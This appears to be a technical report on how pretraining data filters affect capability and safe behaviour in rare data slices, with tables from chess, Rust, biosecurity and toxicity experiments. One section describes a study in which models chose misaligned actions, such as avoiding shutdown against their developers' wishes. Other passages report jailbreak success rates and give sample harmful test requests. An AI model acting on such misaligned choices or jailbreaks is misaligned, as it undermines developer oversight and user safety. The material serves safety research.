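The formula was very accurate for escaping from check, with a typical error of 0.039 in log odds across 15 small chess models. When 10% of the examples were kept, the models' log odds fell by 1.07 on average, and the formula predicted 1.03. The formula also worked for 7B models when 30% of the training targets naming a country's capital were kept. Its typical error there was 0.14, less than half the difference between two sets of models trained from different random seeds. A version that ignored corpus support was off by 0.61.

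The formula did much worse on six other skills. Its typical error was between 0.26 and 0.80 for five of them and 1.7 for a bracket-matching skill. If the formula predicts a success rate of 0.47, an error of 0.8 means the true rate is 0.28 or 0.66. The formula fitted these skills better after Marosi and Antal adjusted it to data from partly filtered models, but a developer who already has such models has less need for a prediction.

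Three of the six were skills that models could not perform at all without direct examples, and the true loss for these was larger than predicted. The formula may therefore underestimate the loss for a rare slice that resembles nothing else in the corpus.

The derivation rests on assumptions that suit chess better than language. One is that the skill's own examples never favor a wrong answer. The rules of chess guarantee this for replies to check, but web pages about a scientific field contain mistakes. Another is that a model represents a position the same way regardless of how many examples it trained on. A model trained on very little text in a dialect may not learn to distinguish it from similar dialects. The published tests of the formula cover narrow skills, so it is only a rough guide for a whole language or field.

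Corpus support can also change when the filter changes. In one experiment, researchers stopped chess models from learning at related positions, where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it. This reduced the corpus support for escaping from check by 63%. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 33% or 19%, roughly in proportion to the number removed. If τ fell by 63% from 0.15, the success rate in the example above would be 0.37 instead of 0.47. A safety filter could easily have this effect, because the features that make it flag one dialect or branch of virology may also make it flag neighboring ones.

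Keeping suspect documents but giving them less weight in training may not avoid the loss. In chess, giving every example a tenth of its normal weight produced the same level of skill as keeping a tenth of the examples at full weight.

### Removing whole documents

Most safety filters delete whole documents, including the text around each example. To compare this with withholding only the answers, Marosi and Antal removed whole chess games that contained a check. They measured delay as the extra general progress a model needed to reach a given level of skill. Removing games caused 78% to 87% as much delay as withholding the same share of answers. Experiments that withhold answers are therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of document filters, at least in chess, though they slightly overestimate the delay.

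They also filtered web text on astronomy, the programming language Rust, and Chinese, which together made up less than 1% of the corpus. For each subject, the filtered models trained on none of the documents that the researchers had labeled as belonging to it. The table shows how often models correctly predicted tokens that require knowledge of the subject.

| Subject | Share of corpus | 20M model, unfiltered | 20M model, filtered | 300M model, unfiltered | 300M model, filtered |
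|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.53% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 45.9% | 33.4% |
| Rust | 0.22% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 69.9% | 45.3% |
| Chinese | 0.15% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 34.1% |

The filtered models kept between 65% and 81% of the unfiltered models' accuracy. Some of this remaining accuracy probably comes from passages that the labels missed, such as a few Chinese sentences on an English page. In all three subjects, filtering lowered accuracy by more percentage points in the larger model. Filtering one subject had almost no effect on the other two.

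Solving the formula for τ using the 300M models' scores gives about 0.55 for Rust and more than 1 for astronomy and Chinese. These values are inflated because they come from average scores, but they are so far above the late chess value of 0.015 that a τ from one slice isn't a reliable way to predict the loss in another.

In a larger test, a 7B model was trained on data with Rust documents cut to 3% of their usual share. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Both models then attempted each of 212 programming tasks ten times. The filtered model's programs compiled 18% of the time and passed the hidden tests 3.8% of the time, compared with 45% and 7.3% for the unfiltered model's. The test used only one model of each kind, so it doesn't show how much these figures would vary between training runs.

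Accuracy on single terms fell by about a third, while the share of programs that compiled fell by more than half. A working program needs many correct tokens in a row, so small losses add up. Scoring one word at a time can therefore underestimate the loss users will experience.

Another chess experiment suggests that multiple-choice tests can miss even more of the loss. It trained models only on games without checks, then tested them on positions with a check. The 64M-parameter model's top-ranked legal move matched the player's move in 67% of positions, nearly as often as a fully trained model's (71%). But it gave legal moves only 51% of its probability, compared with 91% for the fully trained model. A multiple-choice test that listed only legal moves would have found almost no loss, even though nearly half the moves the model produced on its own would have been illegal.

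### Whether the share or the number of examples matters

The formula depends on the share of examples that a filter keeps, not the number. The chess results support this. Keeping 10% of the examples delayed the skill by about the same amount in models from 9.7M to 3.0B parameters, even though the larger models reached a given background loss after less training, and so after fewer examples. A 64M model reached 1.88 nats after 193 million tokens, while a 9.7M model needed 619 million to reach 1.83.

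But chess examples were plentiful. Even with only 1% of them kept, a 64M model would have trained on more than 100,000 by the time its loss reached 1.88 nats. A rare slice may have only a few hundred documents left after filtering.

Research on rarely mentioned facts covers the low end better. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. Facts that many pages mention may also be easier, so the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell.

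BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the rise is fairly even, a filter that removes 90% of the documents lowers accuracy by about 10 points, whether a fact started with 10,000 documents or 1,000. This fits the view that the share of documents removed matters most. But the starting number becomes decisive when the filter could remove every document containing a fact. If a filter has a 10% chance of keeping each document, a fact found in five documents has a 59% chance of losing all of them, while a fact found in 1,000 will almost certainly survive.

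The number of examples a model needs also depends on what else it has learned. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing Rust text, the filtered 7B model recovered half of its lost accuracy. By then, it had trained on 28% as many Rust tokens in total as the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

The Rust model is probably the best available comparison for the rare slice in the worked example. If the slice's 495 surviving documents are as long as an average C4 page, about 430 tokens, they contain roughly 213,000 tokens. The filtered 7B model had trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust. The rare slice also had less to lose, since it began with about 2 million tokens and Rust began with about 9 million. But Rust has much in common with other programming languages, which the filter left in place. For a language without close relatives in the corpus, the remaining data would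 help the model less.

### Filtering text related to biological threats

Experiments with actual safety filters have mostly found small losses. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9B-parameter models in two stages, a main stage of 500 billion tokens and a last stage of 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science and question answering. Their strong filter used only the word list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage and 9% in the last. Their weak filter added the classifier in the last stage, where it removed about 5%. A third version used the classifier in both stages. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data.

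The table shows accuracy on two tests of the target knowledge and four general tests. Random guessing would score 25% on both target tests. The first target test shows the possible answers and leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The second doesn't show the choices and measures which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

| Filter | Target, choices shown | Target, choices hidden | MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | PIQA (everyday physics) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (plausible continuations) |
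|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

These results make a good case for strict filtering. With the answer choices hidden, accuracy on the target knowledge fell to about the level of guessing, while general scores barely fell, even though the word list flags many harmless documents. In a summary for EleutherAI, the research organization that led the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that the results moved them toward thinking that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

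That conclusion is reasonable for subjects that are common on the web, but much less secure for rare slices, because broad tests can't detect their losses. High-school and college biology, for example, are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects. If a filter lowered both scores by 10 points and the subjects counted equally, the MMLU average would fall by only 0.35 points. The researchers did use these two subjects as a separate test of harmless biology. They left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap heavily with the target, so a loss there would not count as damage. The main corpus was in English, so the experiment provides little evidence about other languages.

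The weak filter had another advantage because the researchers replaced the documents it removed in the last stage with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, which may be why the model trained with the weak filter did better on MMLU than the one trained with the strong filter. Other developers could use the same method, but a rare slice may have no approved documents left to use as replacements.

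Small differences in the table are also hard to interpret. The LAMBADA score rose by seven points with the weak filter, but removing biology is unlikely to have made a model that much better at finishing stories. With only one model per filter, the table can't show how much of any difference is due to chance or to other changes in the data. Test format matters too. After extra practice with MMLU-style questions, the weakly filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by 2.0 points on MMLU, up from 1.0. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data may have effects that standard tests miss.

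Chen and colleagues reported a similar pattern for a weapons-data filter they tested at Anthropic. The filter reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third and changed performance on harmless tasks little. The filtered model still scored above chance on the harmful test, so this filter had a milder effect than the biology filters.

### Removing medicine but keeping biology

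Rathi and Radford studied the harmless subject next to the target more closely. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models of 61M to 1.8B parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models this small are too weak for tests of dangerous skills. They measured how well the models predicted papers on medicine, biology, and unrelated subjects.

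One experiment trained 521M-parameter models with thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering kept its advantage over document filtering at every threshold, because many documents mix medical and harmless text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter must either discard a lot of harmless text or let a lot of medical text through.

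The loss can be expressed as a compute slowdown. The largest model with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. For token filtering, the fraction was 1/7,000. The second figure is less certain because it appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used only roughly 900 times as much computing power as the smallest.

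The damage to harmless subjects was small. On multiple-choice tests, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but lost nothing noticeable in other sciences or the humanities, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology. Developers can also express the loss on a harmless slice as an equivalent loss of computing power. For example, a filter that sets a model back to a tenth of its computing power on Scottish Gaelic is easier to judge than one that slightly changes its prediction error.

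The apparent size of the damage also depends on which fields the researchers classified as medicine. They included virology, immunology and neurology but counted public health and psychology as harmless, so losing capability in the first three fields counted as success.

### Whether larger models make up for strict filters

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets a very strict threshold and trains a large enough model. A strict filter removes nearly all of the target text and most of the harmless text on related subjects, but a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521M parameters, stricter filters came closer to the ideal of poor medical ability and good general ability as the models grew. At a given size, however, stricter filters made models worse at everything.

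The argument depends on two conditions that often fail in a rare slice. First, enough harmless text has to remain after filtering. The rare slice in the worked example has only 495 documents left. A larger model may learn more from each one, but it cannot learn words or facts that none of them contain.

Second, the filter has to remove a larger share of the target text than of the harmless text. In the rare slice, it removes 95% of the target text and 90% of the harmless text, so its main effect on a larger model is to leave it short of data.

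The chess results are consistent with the claim about scale, because the filtered models improved in absolute terms even as they fell further behind. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the odds of success grew 1.5-fold for models that never trained on replies to check and fivefold for fully trained models. A developer who only wants the next model to be better at a slice than the last one may be satisfied, but users who compare it with an unfiltered competitor may not be.

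Improving the classifier is a more dependable way to limit the loss of capability than using a larger model. When Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to remove exactly 20% of tokens each, the more accurate ones suppressed medical capability with less harm to capability in other subjects.

### Testing a filter with small models

Developers can measure the loss in their own slices by training small models with and without the filter. A useful set has four models, all with the same starting weights and number of training tokens:

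- one trained on the unfiltered corpus
- one trained on the filtered corpus
- one trained with the whole slice removed, which gives the corpus support
- one trained after removing the same amount of text at random, which shows how much of the loss comes simply from having less varied data.

Results from small models can carry over to large ones. Marosi and Antal used web-text models of 60M to 1B parameters to predict the delay that filtering would cause in six skills in 7B models, with an average error of 0.058 nats. For comparison, keeping 10% of the examples delayed the chess skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats.

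The filter should run from the start of training. When Rathi and Radford turned theirs on 40% of the way through, it was about ten times less effective. A test that saves compute by filtering only the last stage could therefore underestimate both the safety benefit and the damage.

The test documents should come from the unfiltered slice, and people rather than the filter should remove any hazardous ones. Otherwise the test will contain only the kind of text that the filter keeps. Small models usually do too badly on exam questions for the scores to mean much. Rathi and Radford could detect an effect on such tests only with their 1.8B models. Prediction error on held-out documents and accuracy on words specific to the slice are useful measures for models of any size. Developers with a larger model should add tasks that require written answers, since multiple-choice scores may hide the loss.

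Every model's general progress needs to be measured on the same fixed set of text outside the slice. The choice of measure can reverse a result. When Marosi and Antal removed whole molecules instead of withholding answers, models learned a skill 0.19 nats earlier by one measure of background loss and 0.05 nats later by another.

Sampling is harder. The corpus used by O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens. A random sample of 3 billion tokens for training a small model would be 0.6% of the corpus and contain about 30 documents from a slice of 5,000, or three with an f of 0.1. The developer could include the whole slice, but the slice would then make up a far larger share of the training data than it does for the real model. It makes sense to try both. If the loss of capability from filtering is similar in both cases, the estimate is probably sound. If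 not, the developer should report the two results as a range.

Suppose the small model trained on unfiltered data scores 0.60 on a slice and the one trained without the slice scores 0.30. The formula gives a τ of 0.40 and predicts a score of about 0.35 for a filter that keeps a tenth of the slice. If the filtered model scores 0.45, the formula doesn't describe this slice well, and the developer should use the measured loss.

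If it does score 0.35, the filter has multiplied the odds by about 0.36. A large model that scores 0.85 without the filter would then score about 0.67 with it. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a large model makes more general progress than any of the small ones, and corpus support tends to fall with progress. The developer also needs a score from a large unfiltered model, perhaps an earlier release.

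Finally, the developer should repeat the runs with different random seeds. The two sets of 7B models that trained on capitals differed by 0.31 in log odds. An error of up to that size could move the estimate of 0.67 anywhere from 0.60 to 0.73.

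## Checking that safe behaviour still carries over

A filter can affect both a model's knowledge of a slice and its behaviour there. In post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They can't write safety examples for every language and subject, so they rely on the model to apply the same rules in slices that post-training barely covers. That may be harder for a model that was trained on very little text from the slice.

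Filtering out harmful material could weaken refusal, because a model may have to know what such material looks like before it can recognise a request for it. Filtering could also make refusal easier, because an unfamiliar subject stands out. Both hypotheses have some experimental support, though the experiments measured different kinds of safe behaviour.

### Refusing questions about an unfamiliar subject

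Rathi and Radford tested refusal in their largest models, which had 1.8B parameters and, after filtering, little medical knowledge. They trained each model to reply to consumer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to answer ordinary requests normally. They then used a stronger model to count the refusals on new prompts of both kinds.

Token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder, gave the best results. This model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which lets a model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, so it had barely learned to treat the two differently.

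The refusal rate doubled, so the unfiltered model can have refused at most about half of the health questions, even though every health question in its training examples was paired with a refusal. The experiment therefore shows how readily each model learns a rule from light training. More thorough post-training might close the gap.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learned to separate text it had trained on from text it had not. After token removal, medical words are almost new to the model, so it can follow the rule by refusing questions full of unfamiliar words. The loss-masking result fits this account, because that model saw medical words throughout training. The document-filtering result fits less well. That model saw less medical text than the unfiltered model and more than the token-removal model, so if only familiarity mattered, its performance should have fallen between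 theirs, but it did worse than both. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three random seeds but don't describe repeating the pretraining, so a quirk of one pretrained model could explain this result.

They checked their account with probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Probes on the filtered models separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew. But probes on the filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology papers from papers on infectious disease.

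That weakness matters when the rules are more detailed than "refuse everything". For example, a developer may want a model to discuss strokes freely but be careful about how pathogens spread. If the model recognises both subjects only as unfamiliar, it has little basis for treating them differently. The experiment also included no health questions that the models were supposed to answer, so we can't tell from it how many harmless ones a filtered model would refuse.

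Refusals might also spread to slices that nobody meant to restrict. Suppose a filter has wrongly removed 90% of a dialect, and post-training then teaches the model to refuse requests about a subject that it identifies mainly by how unfamiliar the text is. The model could start refusing harmless requests in the dialect too. Rathi and Radford didn't test this, but a developer can do so easily by asking ordinary questions in every slice that lost a lot of data.

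### What exposure to toxic text teaches

Studies of toxic language give more support to the idea that models need some exposure. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5B-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with a toxicity classifier at different thresholds. The table shows the average change relative to a model trained on all the data, over four tests of recognising toxic text and three measures of how much toxic text the model writes.

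| Filter | Data kept | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the least toxic documents | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced the model's ability to recognise toxicity by only about a twentieth on average. The loss varied between tests, with one score falling from 84.2 to 75.6 and another from 91.1 to 90.2. Some of it may come from training on 39% less data. A developer who planned to release the model without post-training could reasonably choose this filter.

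Post-training can change that choice. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1B-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% and trained two models at each level.

They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Prompting means telling the model to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the error in predicting ordinary web text, which rises if a method damages the model. In each cell, the first number is for clean data and the second is for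 data with 10% 4chan posts.

| Treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
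| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |

Training on 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the model trained without them. The advantage was small with supervised fine-tuning and large with DPO. It began to shrink when 4chan posts made up more than about 10% to 15% of the training data.

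Comparing the models at the same steering setting makes the 4chan model look better than it is, because steering damaged its predictions more. It is fairer to compare the clean model under strong steering with the 4chan model under medium steering, since their prediction errors were similar. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, but with so few requests the gap could be due to chance.

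Their explanation is that a model with few examples of a concept stores it in a tangle with other concepts. They measured this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. If each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement of feature i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

In a toy model with 12 features, those with little training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added data. When two concepts are entangled, suppressing one also disturbs the other. Harmful concepts in a rare slice, such as a dialect, could be entangled in the same way, but a toy model is weak evidence that they are.

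In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) measured compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to what most developers care about. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7B-parameter models on different selections of it. After the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, the models complied with almost no harmful requests.

The differences appeared only after the researchers trained the models a little more, on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The model pretrained on unfiltered text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained only on text with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Adding rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data reduced the rate to 20.0%. That model was no more likely to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, at least in a sample of 300.

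Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point gap between the models trained on unfiltered and safe text is too small to establish this without repeated training runs. The fall to 20.0% is larger, but it shows the value of the added lessons and is little evidence about the effect of raw exposure. The most useful result for testing may be that all the models looked equally safe until the extra mathematics training.

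### Knowledge and propensities

These results seem to conflict with the success of filters for biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues, who built those filters, suggest that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, such as scientific facts that appear in only a few documents. They think it works less well on propensities, such as a tendency to write insults or go along with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need any particular document to learn them.

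This is a conjecture made after the results it explains, and the studies behind it differ in their models, data and attacks as well as in what they filtered. It also doesn't fit rare slices well. To refuse a harmful request in Hausa, a model needs both a propensity to refuse and enough knowledge of Hausa to understand the request. A filter that removed most of the Hausa text could leave the propensity intact but still stop the model from applying it in Hausa.

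A model still needs to refuse dangerous requests after filtering has removed the relevant knowledge from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given a passage that contained the answer. A form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects prevented this, and it worked best in combination with filtering. A model that can search the web may find such passages, so developers need to test refusal even on subjects that were filtered out of its training data.

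### Filtering text about AI

In one experiment, filtering did change how models tend to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Their word-list filter for text about AI, including fiction about evil machines, removed 9.30% of the main pretraining data. They trained 6.9B-parameter models with and without this filter, and others with about 1% extra synthetic documents showing AI systems behaving either well or badly.

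The test had 4,174 questions about situations such as designing a successor or avoiding shutdown. Each offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, meaning one that served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered similar scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. All the models had the same post-training. The last column shows the results when the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

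| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training, article questions | Same, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | Same, with an instruction to be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
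| Text about AI removed, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 4% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Filtering cut misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions. After post-training, the difference shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the instructions. Adding good examples without filtering had a much larger effect, and most of it remained after post-training.

The 45% figure for the unfiltered model is hard to interpret. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so part of its score may reflect that bias rather than a preference between the answers. The experiment also used only one model for each row, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting with real tools.

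The third row gives some support to the idea that exposure helps. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. But when the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was about 42%, even with the instruction to be harmless. A developer can't assume that harmful text will help just because post-training comes later.

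Tice and colleagues also found that the kind of good example mattered. Adding fiction about kind and loyal AI characters worked much less well than adding documents about the high-stakes situations in the test. If the same is true for other subjects, a few general lessons about safety won't help much with a rare slice. The examples would need to show the requests that people make in that slice.

### Refusal in low-resource languages

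Much of the other evidence about thin slices concerns low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training. Even so, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 207 safety studies and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated these languages. It cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4's rate of harmful output rose from 1% in English to 35% in low-resource languages, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

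Newer measurements vary. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Each rate comes from only 14 requests. Five refusals out of 14, for example, would give a 95% interval of 16% to 61%, so the order of the four African languages could easily be wrong. A larger exercise with human annotators, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag only slightly behind English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

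A model might fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise the harm or because it recognises it and answers anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) points to the second cause. Models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less data, but they still answered harmless ones, so they hadn't lost the ability to follow instructions. Their internal activity also still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Shifting Qwen2.5-7B's activity in a direction taken from languages with more data made it start refusing again, though the shift had to be stronger for languages with less data.

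Smaller models can seem safe in some languages only because they handle those languages poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that the average rate of harmful answers from four models with 3B to 14B parameters fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. Of the answers that didn't count as harmful, 70.1% were real refusals in English, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages. Many of the rest in those six languages were failures, such as misunderstandings or unusable text. A model that seems safe for this reason may become dangerous as soon as its language skills improve.

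These studies provide evidence about scarce data, but none compared two models that differed only in whether a filter had removed text in the language, so they can't show that filtering weakens refusal. Low-resource languages also tend to have fewer safety examples in post-training, which could explain much of the gap. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training in high-resource languages did not carry over reliably without some training data in the other languages. A filter on pretraining data does not remove the post-training safety examples.

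Still, a filter that removes 90% of the text in a language leaves the model much less to learn from, so a developer should then check for the failures above. The missing experiment would be simple to design. A developer would pretrain one model with the filter and one without, give both the same safety training in English, and compare their refusals in the language that lost the most data.

### Filtering preference data

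Developers also filter the data they use in post-training. Preference data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and a developer may drop the pairs on which annotators disagree. This can remove far more from a rare slice than from common ones. Suppose that two annotators independently choose the better answer with probability a. Then:

share of pairs kept = a² + (1 − a)²

share of kept labels that are right = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

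| Accuracy of each annotator (a) | Pairs kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 91% | 99.7% |
| 0.70 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

Annotators who only half understand a dialect might have an accuracy of 0.70. Dropping the pairs they disagree on makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it removes 42% of the slice, compared with 9% for a slice with good annotators. If the annotators are guessing, it removes half the data without making the remaining labels any more accurate.

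Automatic selection can fail in the same way. Lucas and colleagues report that reward models were right only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, so using one to choose between answers in those languages would be about as accurate as choosing at random.

The formula assumes that every pair has a right answer, but people who know a slice well may disagree for good reasons. In a study by Deas and colleagues, native speakers of African American Language hardly agreed on which texts a language model could appropriately produce. Dropping every disputed pair would remove the borderline cases, and a model needs those to learn where the limits are. None of the filtering experiments in this section tested preference data, so the size of the effect in practice is unclear. Developers can at least count the pairs they drop from each slice and ask another annotator who knows the slice to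 review them.

### A safety test for each slice

A test of safe behaviour needs three kinds of requests from each slice. For a slice on veterinary toxicology, they might look like this:

- **Harmful requests**, such as how to poison a neighbour's dog without anyone noticing.
- **Harmless look-alikes**, which share the vocabulary but not the intent, such as which garden plants are poisonous to dogs.
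- **Borderline cases**, such as what dose of a common painkiller would kill a dog. A worried owner might ask this, and so might someone planning harm.

People who know the slice should write the requests, because a translated English test will miss local slang and kinds of harm. Each request needs a counterpart with the same intent in a well-covered slice, so developers can tell a weakness in the slice from a weakness in the whole model. For borderline cases, developers should write down the acceptable responses before running the test. A partial answer with a warning may be better than full help or a refusal.

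The person or program that judges the answers should use at least four labels: refusal, harmful help, harmless help and failure. Failure covers misunderstandings, replies in the wrong language and unusable text. Someone who speaks the language should check the work of automatic judges. For *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures the gap between English and Somali refusals in open-weight models, one author, a native speaker, checked a sample of the automatic judge's labels.

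Developers should read the results for harmful requests and look-alikes together, because a refusal rate on its own can mislead.

| Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly refuses | Mostly helps | None visible at this level of detail |
| Mostly refuses | Mostly refuses | The model rejects the whole subject or dialect |
| Often helps | Mostly helps | Refusal has not carried over to the slice |
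| Mostly fails | Mostly fails | The model can't understand or write well enough for the test to measure safety |

A good result in the first row doesn't rule out the weakness that Rathi and Radford found with their probes. Where the rules differ within a slice, the test needs requests from both sides of each boundary, such as neurology questions that the model should answer and pathogen questions that it should refuse. Some harmful requests should include a document containing the dangerous information, since a model that lacks that information can pass the ordinary test for that reason alone.

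The developer should run the test after post-training and again after a small amount of unrelated fine-tuning, because the differences between Maini and colleagues' models only appeared after that fine-tuning. The developer also needs to test a model pretrained without the filter and post-trained the same way, to find out whether the filter caused a weakness. If both models fail in the slice, loosening the filter probably won't fix the problem, and writing safety examples for that slice is a better first step.

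## Choosing a threshold for each slice

If tests show that a filter has damaged a slice, the developer can change the threshold for that slice. Deciding what the new threshold should achieve is harder. The developer might want to hold every document to the same standard, spread the losses evenly, guarantee each slice a minimum amount of text, or do the least harm overall, and each aim leads to a different threshold.

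### Six rules and what they give up

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 gardening pages, of which 1% are hazardous, and 10,000 toxicology pages, of which 10% are. The classifier tells hazardous pages from harmless ones equally well in both slices, and its scores are calibrated. The table shows the errors that different rules would cause if the classifier's raw scores for harmless and hazardous pages follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. The rules in the first three rows each remove about 2,450 pages in total.

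| Rule | Gardening: harmless removed | Gardening: hazardous kept | Toxicology: harmless removed | Toxicology: hazardous kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One global threshold (0.10) | 138 | 58 | 1,428 | 159 |
| Equal share removed (12.2%) | 1,146 | 21 | 549 | 325 |
| Equal false positive rate (8.7%) and equal recall (74%) | 857 | 26 | 779 | 262 |
| Threshold of 0.10, but at least 9,000 pages kept per slice | 138 | 58 | 388 | 388 |

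The global threshold holds every page to the same standard. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that no other rule does better overall if each kind of error does the same harm in every slice. In the table, the global threshold removes fewer harmless pages and keeps fewer hazardous ones than the two rules below it. But it removes 16% of the harmless toxicology pages and only 1.4% of the harmless gardening pages, because far more toxicology pages look risky.

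Removing the same share of every slice protects each one from an unusually large cut. It also works when nobody knows what the scores mean, since only their order matters. But it ignores base rates. If a filter removes 5% of every slice, at least four-fifths of the pages it removes from a slice that is 1% hazardous will be harmless, and at least half of the hazardous pages in a slice that is 10% hazardous will remain.

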